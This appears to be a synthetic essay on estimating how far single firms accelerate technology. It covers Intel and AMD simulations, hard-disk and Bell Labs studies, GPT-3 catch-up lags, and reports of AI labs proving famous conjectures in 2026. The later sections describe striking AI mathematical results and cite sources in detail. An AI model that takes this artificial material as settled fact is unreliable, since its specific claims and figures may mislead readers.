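Here a measures how efficient the firm's research is. The estimate of a is 0.001 for Intel when it has the best chip. A budget of $1,672 million a quarter then gives a success rate of about 63 percent, and doubling the budget raises this only to 77 percent. A firm that has fallen behind gets more from each dollar because it can learn from the leader. When it is one step behind, its research is about four times as efficient as at the frontier. This is how the model accounts for spillovers, and it helps explain how AMD kept up on a small budget.

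Buyers decide each quarter whether to buy a new processor or keep the one they have. They expect chips to improve and prices to fall, so they may wait. Firms take this into account, and they also know that someone who buys today is unlikely to buy again next quarter.

Goettler and Gordon then estimated seven unknowns, including how much buyers care about speed and how efficient each firm's research is. They chose the values that made the simulated industry most like the real one on 15 features, such as average prices and rates of improvement. Finally, they removed AMD from the model, worked out how Intel and its customers would behave in a world where AMD had never existed, and simulated the industry again. They didn't consider a merger, in which Intel would have gained AMD's engineers and products.

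The number of firms never changes in the data, so the study's conclusions about competition come entirely from its estimates of the costs and benefits of innovation and the assumption that firms respond to them sensibly.

### Why Intel would have improved faster alone

Without AMD, the best available processor would have improved 4.2 percent faster. Buyers would still have been worse off by $12 billion a year, because prices would have been about 50 percent higher.

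The result is plausible because Intel competes with the chips it has already sold, whether or not AMD exists. Processors hardly wear out, and 82 percent of the personal computers people bought in 2004 were replacements, so most buyers already had a working machine. If a monopolist stopped improving its chips, it would soon have few buyers.

AMD gives Intel a second reason to innovate, since a better chip takes customers from AMD. But AMD also forces Intel to charge less, which makes each improvement less profitable. With the estimated values, the lower profits have a slightly larger effect on innovation. Intel alone would have spent about twice as much on research as the two firms together, $1,672 million a quarter instead of $830 million. The extra money yields very little, partly because the formula has diminishing returns and partly because a firm that is always in the lead can't save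 money by catching up.

The table shows several simulated versions of the industry. The last column gives the time each would need to match the progress Intel and AMD together make in ten years.

| Industry | Chance per quarter that the best chip improves | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 59.9% | 10.0 |
| Intel alone | 62.4% | 9.6 |
| Intel and an exact copy of Intel | 50.1% | 12.0 |
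| The same, with no learning from the leader | 43.8% | 13.7 |
| A planner who maximizes total benefit to buyers and firms | 86.9% | 6.9 |

The rival's strength matters far more than its existence. If Intel competed against a copy of itself, price competition would be so intense that research would hardly be profitable, and progress would be slower than with AMD as the rival. In the model, AMD slows progress only a little because it is a weak competitor. AMD had to sell its chips at a steep discount because buyers would pay $194 more for an Intel chip of the same speed.

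A related simulation concerns Intel's alleged efforts to shut AMD out of the market, over which Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion in 2009. In the simulation, progress is fastest when AMD can't sell to half of all buyers. It is then 4.8 percent faster than when AMD competes everywhere, and slightly faster than when there is no AMD at all.

### Converting a rate into a date

To turn a change in the rate of progress into a time shift, let r be the rate with the firm and r′ the rate without it. Progress that takes T years with the firm would take T × r/r′ years without it, so:

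Counterfactual acceleration = T × r/r′ − T

For AMD over ten years, this is 10 × 0.599/0.624 − 10, or −0.4 years, which means that AMD slowed the technology by about five months. Because this is a change in the rate, the gap would grow over time, from about two and a half months after five years to about a year after 25.

The same effect can look larger when expressed as performance. At the duopoly's rate, ten years bring about 24 improvements of 20 percent each, which make the best chip about 79 times as fast. Intel alone would have made about 25 improvements, for a chip 95 times as fast. The gap is only one improvement, and the industry made one about every five months, but someone who wanted to make AMD look harmful could say that its presence left the best chip a sixth slower.

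An effect of this size could not be detected in a single history. If each quarter's success is independent, the number of improvements in a decade has a standard deviation of about three, which is three times the effect of removing AMD.

The figure may also be imprecise. In the simulated industry, Intel improves its chips about 7 percent more often than it really did, an error larger than the 4.2 percent effect. Much of this error probably cancels out because it affects the simulations with and without AMD alike, but some may not. The estimate also changed considerably before publication. In a draft, *Competition and Innovation in the Microprocessor Industry*, Goettler and Gordon (2009) put the gain in speed at 6.4 percent, or about seven months a decade, and the loss to buyers at only $5 billion a year.

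If the model is roughly right, removing AMD would probably have changed the pace of the technology by months per decade rather than years. Whether the technology would have advanced faster or slower is much less certain than the size of the change.

### What reverses the sign

AMD speeds up progress in several versions of the model, and some of the changes needed are modest.

The result depends on how the firms set prices. If both firms ignore that selling a chip today loses them a customer tomorrow, they charge less and innovate less, and the drop is larger for a monopolist. The best chip then improves in 44.7 percent of quarters with AMD and 43.8 percent without it. Ten years of progress would take about 10.2 years if AMD had never existed, so AMD brings the technology forward by two or three months a decade. A researcher who treated processors as goods that people use up and buy again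 could easily have reached the opposite conclusion from the same data.

The sign also depends on how many buyers are getting their first computer, since they have no old processor to keep using instead. If enough of them arrive each quarter, a monopolist can sell to them without improving its product much, and a rival then speeds up progress. Goettler and Gordon set the flow of new buyers to match the growth of computer ownership in American households, and they acknowledge that faster growth could reverse their main result.

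Buyers' tastes matter in a similar way. If buyers care a lot about speed and little about price, there is more innovation with two firms than with one, but the estimated preferences of processor buyers are far from that case.

The effect of a second firm depends on how much a follower learns from the leader. With the estimated amount of learning, two equal firms innovate less than a monopolist, because each expects the other to catch up quickly. With no learning, whichever firm falls behind eventually gives up, and the leader reduces its effort. In between, a follower can keep competing, but the leader still has a lot to gain from staying ahead. At 40 percent of the estimated amount, two equal firms innovate 11.2 percent faster than a monopolist, so removing one of them would delay ten years of progress by about 13 months.

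If chips wore out, the monopolist's advantage would grow, even though old chips would compete less with new ones. Buyers who expect to keep a chip for a short time care less about which one is slightly better, so competing firms gain less by outdoing each other.

Every version of the model excludes entry, so no other company takes AMD's place. Progress by the suppliers of chipmaking equipment is also held constant. If AMD's orders helped pay for better lithography machines, removing AMD would have slowed Intel, an effect the simulation can't show. If those machines limited how fast chips could improve, Intel's doubled research budget would have achieved even less.

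### The 2014 follow-up

Goettler and Gordon returned to the subject in *Competition and product innovation in dynamic oligopoly* (2014), with a model in which firms can enter and leave. They chose most of the model's values for illustration instead of estimating them from an industry, and its goods aren't durable. The paper is therefore about how competition works in general, and its results neither confirm nor correct the 4.2 percent figure.

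The main result is that innovation rises and then falls as buyers switch more readily to better products, a pattern that economists call an inverted U. When buyers hardly switch at all, firms gain little by improving. As switching becomes easier, a better product wins more customers, so firms innovate more. Eventually the market becomes close to winner-take-all, followers stop trying, and the leader can safely slow down.

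The decline depends on how far behind the leader new firms start. When they all start well behind, they pose little threat to the leader. If a new firm has even a 10 percent chance of starting level with the leader, the leader keeps innovating and most of the decline disappears. The average number of firms also falls, from more than six to fewer than three, as buyers become more willing to switch. If the number of firms is held fixed, the inverted U disappears and innovation simply falls.

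This is probably the most useful part of the follow-up for someone estimating a firm's time shift. The earlier model compares an Intel that always has one rival with an Intel that never has any. In a field that others can enter, the removal scenario needs an estimate of who would enter and how far behind they would start. An industry could lose its one visible competitor with little change in pace if a credible newcomer could enter, but without the newcomer the leader might stop innovating. In the 2014 model, a leader that faces no entry stops innovating once it is far enough ahead, because its customers own no old product that it has to beat.

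### Hard disks and the cost of replacing one's own product

*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013) shows how a company's earlier products can have the opposite effect. It examines the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch hard disk drives, which stored data in personal computers, between 1981 and 1998. The data list the world's manufacturers year by year, 178 in total. Across several such changes in drive size, only about half of the established firms ever adopted the new size, and those that did were roughly two years behind the newcomers.

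Igami also had a single world market and so had to simulate. In the model, an established firm decides each year whether to leave, keep making the old drives or pay a one-time cost to start making the new ones. Potential newcomers decide whether to enter. Igami uses data on prices and sales to estimate the profits available to each kind of firm, then finds the costs that best explain what the firms did.

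Established firms were slower than newcomers to adopt the new drives largely because the new drives would take sales from their old ones. Their estimated cost of adoption was less than half that of newcomers, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the delay. To measure the effect of the lost sales, Igami simulated splitting each established firm into two independent companies, one making old drives and one free to make new ones. In the baseline simulation, the share of newcomers that had adopted was on average 10.3 percentage points higher than the share of established firms. The split cut this gap to 5.3 points. In the published version, Igami (2017) attributes at least 57 percent of the gap to the lost sales.

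This is compatible with the Intel study, in which a firm's past sales push it to innovate, because the two studies examine different incentives. A chip that Intel sold three years ago earns Intel nothing more, so Intel wants its owner to replace it. A disk maker's old model is still on sale, so the company loses some of the income from it when customers switch to a new one. Each study also leaves out the other's mechanism. Goettler and Gordon's firms sell only one product at a time, while Igami's buyers choose each year without regard to what they own. A real company may well face both pressures, and neither study shows which would be stronger.

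Rivalry made established disk makers adopt 3.5-inch drives faster. When the firms in Igami's model ignore how their decisions affect rivals, the gap widens to 16.5 points, because established firms no longer hurry to discourage others from adopting. But the gap measures how far established firms trailed newcomers, not a delay to the technology, since newcomers were already selling 3.5-inch drives while the established firms hesitated.

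Later work on the same industry suggests that the number of remaining firms matters most when it is small. In *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, Igami and Uetake (2020) studied the two decades in which about a dozen disk makers consolidated into three. They found a plateau-shaped relationship between competition and innovation, with more competition making little difference beyond some point. It is hard to establish where the plateau starts. In their draft, Igami and Uetake (2016) recommended stopping mergers once five or fewer firms remain, whereas the published version supports the usual limit of three.

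In models like these, researchers can't separately estimate a firm's entry cost, its operating cost and what it could recover by closing from its decisions to enter, stay or leave, even with more data of the same kind. They usually set one of the three to zero. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, this choice is harmless for some hypothetical changes, but for others it can reverse the sign of the predicted effect. The problem is worse when firms respond to one another, because an error about one firm's costs also distorts the predicted response of its rivals. One remedy is to report the range of results that fit the data.

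The models also usually assume that firms predict their rivals' behavior correctly. The survey describes a study of where McDonald's and Burger King opened restaurants in Britain, which found that Burger King's expectations were significantly wrong. Assuming they were correct made competition look less important than it was. Companies working on a new technology probably predict their rivals' behavior even less accurately than fast-food chains do.

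### When the law changes who may use an invention

Igami also uses the model to examine the effect of controlling an idea. Rodime, a Scottish company, was the first to make 3.5-inch drives in volume, in 1983, and in 1986 it patented the concept of a 3.5-inch drive. Other manufacturers had regarded the size as part of a shared standard. Several firms paid Rodime for licenses before American courts rejected the patent's main claims in 1995 and 1996.

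Igami simulated a surprise ruling in 1988 that upheld Rodime's patent and forced other companies to stop making the drives. In the simulation, the total benefit to buyers and firms through 1998 fell by 48 percent, from $117.6 billion to $61 billion. Rodime's ability to slow the field came almost entirely from the patent. Removing the company in 1983 would have had no comparable effect, since others were about to make the same drives.

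The history of Bell Labs includes real events of this kind. In 1952 its parent company, AT&T, began to license its transistor patents widely and held symposia where Bell's engineers taught other companies how to make transistors. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2022), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, used later patents to track how the technology spread. Its use in new inventions, including those in other fields, rose sharply after the licensing began. Both the licenses and the teaching contributed to the rise, but this use did not increase further when AT&T later reduced its royalties.

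This suggests that access and instruction mattered more than price. The evidence on timing is weaker, because Bell had announced the more practical junction transistor only a year before, and other companies might have become much more interested in 1952 even on the old terms. But that would not explain why lower royalties made no difference. The result also fits the earlier evidence that much of the skill in making semiconductors was hard to write down.

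The second event gives a better comparison. The US government had sued AT&T in 1949 for shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. The case ended in January 1956 with a settlement known as a consent decree. AT&T was not broken up, but it agreed to stay out of other industries and to license all its existing patents free of charge. This made nearly 8,000 patents available at once, covering far more than telephones.

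*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and colleagues, 2020) compares these patents with other owners' patents of the same age and technical class that had received the same number of citations before the lawsuit. A patent that cites an earlier one usually builds on it in some way. If citations to the two groups would otherwise have continued alike, any difference after 1956 is the effect of the decree. The decree changed the terms for some inventions but not for similar ones, which provides the comparison group that the Intel study lacked.

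Other companies' citations to Bell's patents rose by about 17 percent in the first five years. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for most of the increase. Their citations rose by about a third, compared with about 6 percent for large, established firms, which could more easily have negotiated a license before.

There was no increase in the field of telecommunications equipment. AT&T still made its own equipment and was by far the largest buyer of it, so a newcomer with free access to the patents had few potential customers.

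A 17 percent rise in citations probably reflects a much smaller rise in the rate of progress. Some inventors who built on Bell's patents after 1956 would otherwise have built on someone else's, possibly including those in the comparison group. That would make the difference between the groups larger than the gain to the field. Much of any field's progress also doesn't depend on one company's patents. If progress had sped up by the full 17 percent, five years of follow-on work would have taken 4.3 years, and AT&T's control of its patents would have been delaying the affected fields by about nine months every five years.

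A removal estimate combines a firm's effect on when a discovery is made with its effect on how soon others can use it. These studies separate the two. Bell's discovery of the transistor brought the first working version forward by perhaps six months. Its licensing and teaching then helped others use the device sooner than if it had kept the knowledge to itself. But Bell also held thousands of other patents on ordinary terms, which slowed some of the people who wanted to build on them. An estimator should therefore ask what the firm did with a discovery as well as how soon somebody else would have made it.

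The 1956 decree provides little evidence about what would have happened without Bell Labs, because the inventions already existed. Opening old patents can't undo past discoveries, but companies might invest less in research if they expected courts to do the same to their next inventions. A comparison of existing patents can't detect that effect.

### Applying a result to another industry

Goettler and Gordon's own simulations show why it is unsafe to apply the Intel study's 4.2 percent to another pair of rivals. It is better to find the conditions that produced the result and check whether the other industry shares them.

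The Intel result depends mainly on most customers already owning a product that still works. This is true of phones and cars in rich countries, but much less true of products that people rent by the month or that most customers are buying for the first time. People who subscribe to an AI model own no earlier version of it. They may compare the new model with the old one, but if they stop paying, they lose access to both. The argument that a monopolist must improve on the products it has already sold is therefore much weaker for a company selling such subscriptions, and the versions of the economic model in which a rival speeds up progress are probably a better guide.

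The effect of removing a firm also depends on its position. AMD was a follower with a small budget, good access to Intel's technology and a weak brand. In the model, a leader gains nothing from the firms behind it, so the effect of removing AMD is a poor guide to the effect of removing a leader from whom others were learning. Removing Intel and keeping AMD could produce a far larger effect.

What we can learn from a legal change depends on what it made available. The consent decree covered patents, which competitors could already read, so it is reasonable evidence about what happens when a company gives up a legal right to exclude others, but poor evidence about a company that keeps its methods secret. The 1952 symposia are a closer parallel to a secretive company, because the companies that attended learned things that the patents alone didn't teach them.

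If the conditions differ, an estimator can sometimes rerun the model with values from the new industry. The result is worth using if its sign stays the same across all plausible values. If the sign changes, as it does for Intel and AMD when new buyers arrive quickly enough, the estimate should be a range that includes zero.

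## Measuring how soon rivals match a leading AI lab

AI companies report their models' scores on many of the same tests, which makes it easy to measure a catch-up lag, the observed time between a leader reaching a capability and the next firm matching it. An analyst picks a capability, such as solving 80 percent of the problems in a test, finds the first model to reach it and the first from a different company to do so, and subtracts the earlier date from the later one.

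As with the runners-up in the chip industry, the rival may have relied on the leader's work or slowed down after losing, so the lag needs correcting before it gives the leader's time shift:

Delay without the leader = observed lag + time the rival saved because of the leader − time the rival lost because of the leader

If a rival took six months to match the leader and would have needed another eight without the leader's papers, former staff and example, removing the leader delays the capability by 14 months. If the rival instead spent five of the six months holding back because second place didn't seem worth the money, removing the leader delays it by only one month.

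Even the corrected figure covers only the milestones the leader reached first. Like the race model's hindsight figure, it is larger than the leader's average effect across all milestones.

### GPT-3 and the models that followed

OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), in May 2020. Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, traces how long other organizations took to match it. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, 7 months after GPT-3. Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of about the same quality, after 23 months, and made its trained parameters available to researchers who applied for them.

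The 7-month figure runs from the date OpenAI told the world about GPT-3 to the date DeepMind finished building Gopher. Those are different kinds of event. DeepMind didn't publish Gopher until December 2021, and Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months earlier than it did. The choice of dates changes the lag considerably:

| Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes GPT-3 (May 2020) | DeepMind has built Gopher (December 2020) | 7 months |
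| OpenAI could have published GPT-3 (January 2020) | DeepMind has built Gopher (December 2020) | 11 months |
| OpenAI publishes GPT-3 (May 2020) | DeepMind publishes Gopher (December 2021) | 19 months |
| OpenAI publishes GPT-3 (May 2020) | Meta releases OPT-175B (May 2022) | 23 months |

The 11-month figure is the closest measure of when the capability existed, and it is a minimum because OpenAI must have finished the model before writing the paper. The later dates matter more for measuring when other people could use or study such a model. An outsider in 2021 who knew only what companies had published would have thought DeepMind was still behind.

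Cottier found that the cost of computing power was the main obstacle for followers. GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million in computing, and experiments and failed attempts brought the total to roughly $49 million. Meta spent about $1.7 million on its final run and about $6 million in total. Much of the saving came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. A company that wanted a model like GPT-3 in 2020 therefore had good reason to wait, and some of the lag reflects falling prices.

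Finding skilled people was the next obstacle. Cottier estimates that a group with a computing budget of about $10 million needed around four people with a combined two years of experience training models with at least a billion parameters. A group with $2 million couldn't afford many mistakes, and only the top three to seven labs had the skill and hardware to succeed on that budget. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to copy GPT-3 and failed. Data and ideas were much less of a problem, since data cost far less than computing and most of the ideas were public.

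But Cottier estimates that Meta's OPT-175B project took only 78 days of those 23 months, including 33 days of training. For most of the period, Meta either hadn't decided to make a copy or was waiting until it could do so cheaply with better tools. Its engineers also used Megatron-LM, open-source software for training very large models, which the chip company Nvidia had extended after GPT-3 came out. A lag like this is poor evidence of how long Meta would have needed to build such a model if nobody else had built GPT-3 and Meta had badly wanted one.

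DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power. In Cottier's view, they lacked the insight into how useful models like GPT-3 would be and how predictably they would improve with size. DeepMind was paying more attention than Google and caught up first. Google took an estimated 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with its PaLM model.

GPT-3 supplied some of that insight. Cottier thinks publicity about its abilities sped up followers the most, ahead of donated computing power and open-source software. Excitement rose sharply only when people began posting examples of what they had done with the model, some time after the paper appeared. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues there had started building larger language models before GPT-3, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push." DeepMind was thus partly an independent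 rival and partly a follower, and it had hired at least one person with inside knowledge of OpenAI's work.

Labs can also lengthen a lag by withholding their results. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by nine, partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. It believes both delays probably slowed others significantly. OpenAI's staff evidently thought a rival might be close, since one senior member described the wait as nerve-racking because it would have been damaging if someone else had published first.

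### From GPT-3's lag to its time shift

Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger models by six months, with a 90 percent range of 1 to 18 months. Adding the 7-month lag gives a delay of 13 months without GPT-3, with a range of 8 to 25. The sum leaves out any time that DeepMind lost because of OpenAI, but there is little sign that it lost much. The sum also overstates the delay somewhat, because Gopher was better than GPT-3 and DeepMind could presumably have matched GPT-3 a little sooner.

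Cottier also estimated directly that if OpenAI hadn't published its papers, another group would have needed about 6 months (again 1 to 18) to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it. Scaling laws describe how language models predictably improve with size, data and computing power. This figure is lower partly because finding the scaling laws would be enough, even though a lab that had just found them would still have had to build the model.

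A third approach asks when people would have expected such a model. On the average trend in the computing power that developers used for training, a model of GPT-3's size was due in June 2022, 25 months after the real one. Allowing for the fact that some models were always well above the trend, it was due in July 2020, only 2 months late. And a researcher who had trained large models thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year early. Cottier gave these weights of 30, 50 and 20 percent, so the combined estimate is:

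0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

The methods' estimates differ a great deal, which the average doesn't show. A lab that is ahead of a trend also hasn't necessarily sped up the technology, since a rival may have been ahead of the trend too.

Together these figures suggest that GPT-3 came about six months to a little over a year early because of OpenAI. They all depend on one researcher's judgment, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They also apply only to a scenario in which OpenAI existed but didn't produce or publicize GPT-3. If nobody had founded OpenAI, the field would also have lacked the company's earlier language models, but some of its staff would have been working at Google or DeepMind.

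### Open-weight models in late 2026

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model is available only through its developer's service. The gap between the two is the catch-up lag that researchers now track most closely. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

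The lag depends on which capability is measured. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). General benchmarks may make followers look closer to the leader than they are, because followers know which tests will be used to judge them and can prepare for those. But the two estimates also used different methods and are seven weeks apart, which matters because new models arrive so often.

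A lag like this grows between the follower's releases and shrinks with each new one. Suppose the leaders improve steadily and a follower releases a model every six months, each three months behind on release day. Just before the next release, the follower is nine months behind, and its average lag is six months. Measuring on release day therefore gives half the average lag. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026), Amazon had released Ergo only two days before Raschka made the comparison.

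The comparison with public models also leaves out models that the leading labs have built but not released. OpenAI and Anthropic used internal models to produce their mathematical results of autumn 2026, so the lag behind the best existing model was longer than three months, by an unknown amount.

The bigger difficulty in estimating one lab's contribution is that an open-weight developer is usually the wrong rival to measure. If OpenAI closed tomorrow, another closed lab, such as Anthropic or Google, would probably be the first to reach OpenAI's next milestone, so the relevant lag is between those companies. GPT-3 and Gopher provide one such measurement from 2020. Release dates make the lag harder to measure for 2026, because each lab uses its strongest models internally first and chooses when to release them.

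### Followers that train on the leader's outputs

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower sends the leader's model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This takes far fewer resources than working out how to produce such good answers independently, but the follower can't begin until the leader has finished its model.

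Suppose the leader reaches some capability in January 2027 and a follower distills it by April, a lag of three months. Working alone, the follower would have needed until January 2029. If the leader was the only possible source, the capability would have arrived two years later without the leader, a delay eight times the lag. If the leader had instead taken a year longer, the follower would also have finished a year later, leaving the lag at three months. So a short, steady lag can mean that the follower depends on the leader as easily as it can mean that the follower is about to overtake.

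A distiller needs a strong model to learn from, but that model can come from any firm. If a second closed lab would have reached the same capability independently in February 2027, removing the first lab delays the capability by one month, and the follower can distill from the second lab and finish in May. Removing both labs would delay the follower by almost two years. Its progress would therefore depend heavily on the closed labs as a group but very little on either one, as with labs A and B earlier.

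Sources disagree about how much of the Chinese labs' progress comes from distillation. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters cites an unnamed American official as saying that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The American government and the developers have opposing interests in the answer. A better test would be to measure how the lag changes when American companies block the accounts that collect their models' outputs. If it hardly changes, the Chinese labs can do most of the work themselves.

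### Two proofs in four hours

Several times in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced the same result almost simultaneously. These cases look like strong evidence that either lab could replace the other.

On October 26 OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a long list of logical conditions all hold. *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026), a report for the Russian science magazine N+1, describes the two refutations as independent and notes that OpenAI's method also counts the solutions. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) adds that both labs date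 the core discovery to October 16. The article gives no source for the date, so such a remarkable coincidence shouldn't carry much weight.

Four weeks later, a proof appeared that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains the conjecture through two functions of a square table of numbers. The determinant adds certain products of the entries and subtracts others, while the permanent adds all of the same products. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly. Valiant conjectured that no method using only addition and multiplication can calculate the permanent similarly fast, even if it freely reuses earlier results. Many experts saw this as a step toward settling whether P equals NP, the most famous question in the field.

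*黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Anthropic posted its proof on November 23, American time, and OpenAI posted one 3 hours and 47 minutes later. Anthropic's paper was 70 pages long, with 73,000 lines of proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI's was 30 pages long, with 440,000 lines of Lean.

The two papers were released four hours apart, but the gap between the discoveries may be very different. OpenAI is unlikely to have found, written up and formalized such a proof in four hours, so it almost certainly had the result before Anthropic's paper appeared. OpenAI says it had the result by November 6 but has offered no evidence. It was probably still preparing its paper and hurried to release it when Anthropic's appeared. Neither company has disclosed how long its model worked on the problem, so Anthropic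 could have finished before or after OpenAI.

For this one theorem, then, removing Anthropic would have delayed publication by somewhere between a few hours and perhaps a few weeks. The choice of milestone makes a small difference. Both papers show that the number of steps needed for a table with n rows grows faster than any polynomial in n, but Anthropic's minimum is higher:

Anthropic: exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3)))

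OpenAI: exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4)))

Without Anthropic, the theorem would still have been proved, but with a slightly weaker bound. OpenAI's paper extends the theorem to circuits that only approximate the permanent, and that extension would be missing without OpenAI.

Removing OpenAI might also have affected Anthropic's proof. 新智元 points out that Anthropic's paper cites an OpenAI manuscript. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a weaker lower bound relating the permanent to the determinant among the large batch of results OpenAI released in early October. The citation shows that the two efforts weren't completely separate, though Anthropic's model may not have needed the earlier work.

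The cryptography announcement is the weakest of the three cases. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies said that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They may have found the same weaknesses or quite different ones. Because they announced their findings together, the date does not show who was first or by how long.

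### Why the labs might coincide

Chance, shared methods and mutual influence could each produce simultaneous results, and they have different implications for the time shift.

The labs' methods are similar. Both train very large language models on much the same scientific literature, run many copies at once and check the output with Lean. If both labs' models reach the strength a problem requires at around the same time, the labs will solve it at around the same time too. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) wrote that the techniques in the two VP ≠ VNP papers look similar, with both using an elaborate compression step followed by diagonalization, one of the oldest methods in the field. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, also found that the papers share some ideas but differ in certain key steps.

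This kind of similarity makes each lab easier to replace, at least if one closed now. It is much less informative about what would have happened if one had never been founded. The labs may be similar because years of published papers and departing staff have carried methods between them, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Without that history, the remaining lab might not have been able to prove anything in November 2026.

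The labs also influence each other's choice of problems. In August, after an OpenAI model had solved ten major open problems, people tried other models on them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a report that two other models, Sol and Fable, had since solved one of the ten through their ordinary chat interfaces, by proving that nonsofic groups, a type of infinite group, exist. His explanation is that often the only barrier is asking the right question and letting the model work.

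This resembles what Cottier found about GPT-3. The followers already had the ability but lacked a reason to use it on that task. An estimator can infer from a lag of a few days after such an announcement that the rival's model was strong enough, but not when anyone at the rival lab would have thought to try. This matters less for well-known conjectures, since everyone knows they are worth trying. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* observes that the AI companies seem particularly keen to settle P versus NP, so it isn't surprising that both were working on the closely related problem.

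### Results that only one lab announced

Other famous results from the same months each came from a single lab. On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that the work took 88 hours and 10,000 AI agents, and that the proof shows the equations can break down. In November, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, after 41 days of work. Neither lab followed the other's result with its own proof within hours, the way OpenAI did for VP ≠ VNP.

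These results did not necessarily have a long lag, because rivals usually drop a problem once someone has published the solution. A theorem therefore gets a second date only if the other lab finishes before publication, so the estimator can measure a lag for proofs only when it is very short. Test scores eventually provide a second date because a rival's model keeps improving after a competitor's release until it matches the competitor's scores.

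The mix of results proved by one lab and by both still allows a rough calculation of how soon a rival would match a result. Of five prominent results (Navier–Stokes, the Riemann hypothesis, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, VP ≠ VNP, and the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI proved in October), two were simultaneous. The calculation assumes that a winner typically keeps a result private for 17 days, as OpenAI says it did with VP ≠ VNP, and that the other lab has a constant chance of finding it independently. If the other lab would need a year on average, the chance that it finishes within 17 days is 4.6 percent, and the chance of two or more coincidences among five results is about 2 percent. If it would need two months on average, those chances rise to 24 and 35 percent.

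An average lag of a year between the two labs therefore fits poorly, and one of a few months or less fits much better. This is the best estimate of the lag between leading closed labs that the mathematical results can provide, but it is rough. The five problems were listed because they made the news, and simultaneous proofs are more newsworthy. The labs' successes were probably not independent, which makes coincidences more common at any given average lag. A few coincidences would also be unremarkable in a larger set of problems. Самойлова notes that OpenAI's model had solved 372 problems by early October. If Anthropic had been working on all of them and needed a year for each on average, it would have matched about 17 within 17 days by chance.

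OpenAI's agents needed less than four days for the Navier–Stokes work, which is another reason to doubt that a solitary result implies a large time shift. A rival with an equally strong model, enough computing power and the idea of trying could presumably have done the same in a similar time. Without OpenAI, the delay would then be almost entirely the wait for such a model and for someone to try it on the problem.

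## Putting a number on ChatGPT and on Anthropic

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The language model behind it was already finished and other companies had similar ones, so the release itself added little to what AI could do. It affected the pace of the field mostly through spillovers, by attracting investors, alarming competitors and drawing in new companies. A catch-up lag doesn't measure these effects, so estimates have been based on investment or on rivals' plans instead.

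Most of the explicit estimates come from online discussions in 2023 among people worried about AI risks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can.

| Removal scenario | What would have come later | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI doesn't release ChatGPT | AGI | 1 to 4 weeks |
| OpenAI doesn't release ChatGPT | AGI | 8 to 16 weeks |
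| OpenAI doesn't release ChatGPT or GPT-4 | A similar product from Google or another company | About 6 months |
| Nobody founds Anthropic | ChatGPT and GPT-4, and through them advanced AI | 3 to 5 months |
| OpenAI doesn't bet on GPT-3 or on training with human feedback | A model like ChatGPT | 3 to 7 years |

Much of the spread comes from the different scenarios and milestones. Only the first two rows are a real disagreement about the same thing.

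### Converting $10 billion into weeks

A researcher who had worked at OpenAI on the training method behind ChatGPT gave the estimate of 1 to 4 weeks, and a critic of that work gave the estimate of 8 to 16 weeks. The critic argued that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. The critic estimated that the world was investing $200 billion to $500 billion a year, including internal spending by companies like Google and Microsoft. This total might vary by half from year to year, and about half of that variation might depend on how well AI products did. The performance of AI products would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and the critic attributed 8 to 20 percent of that to ChatGPT.

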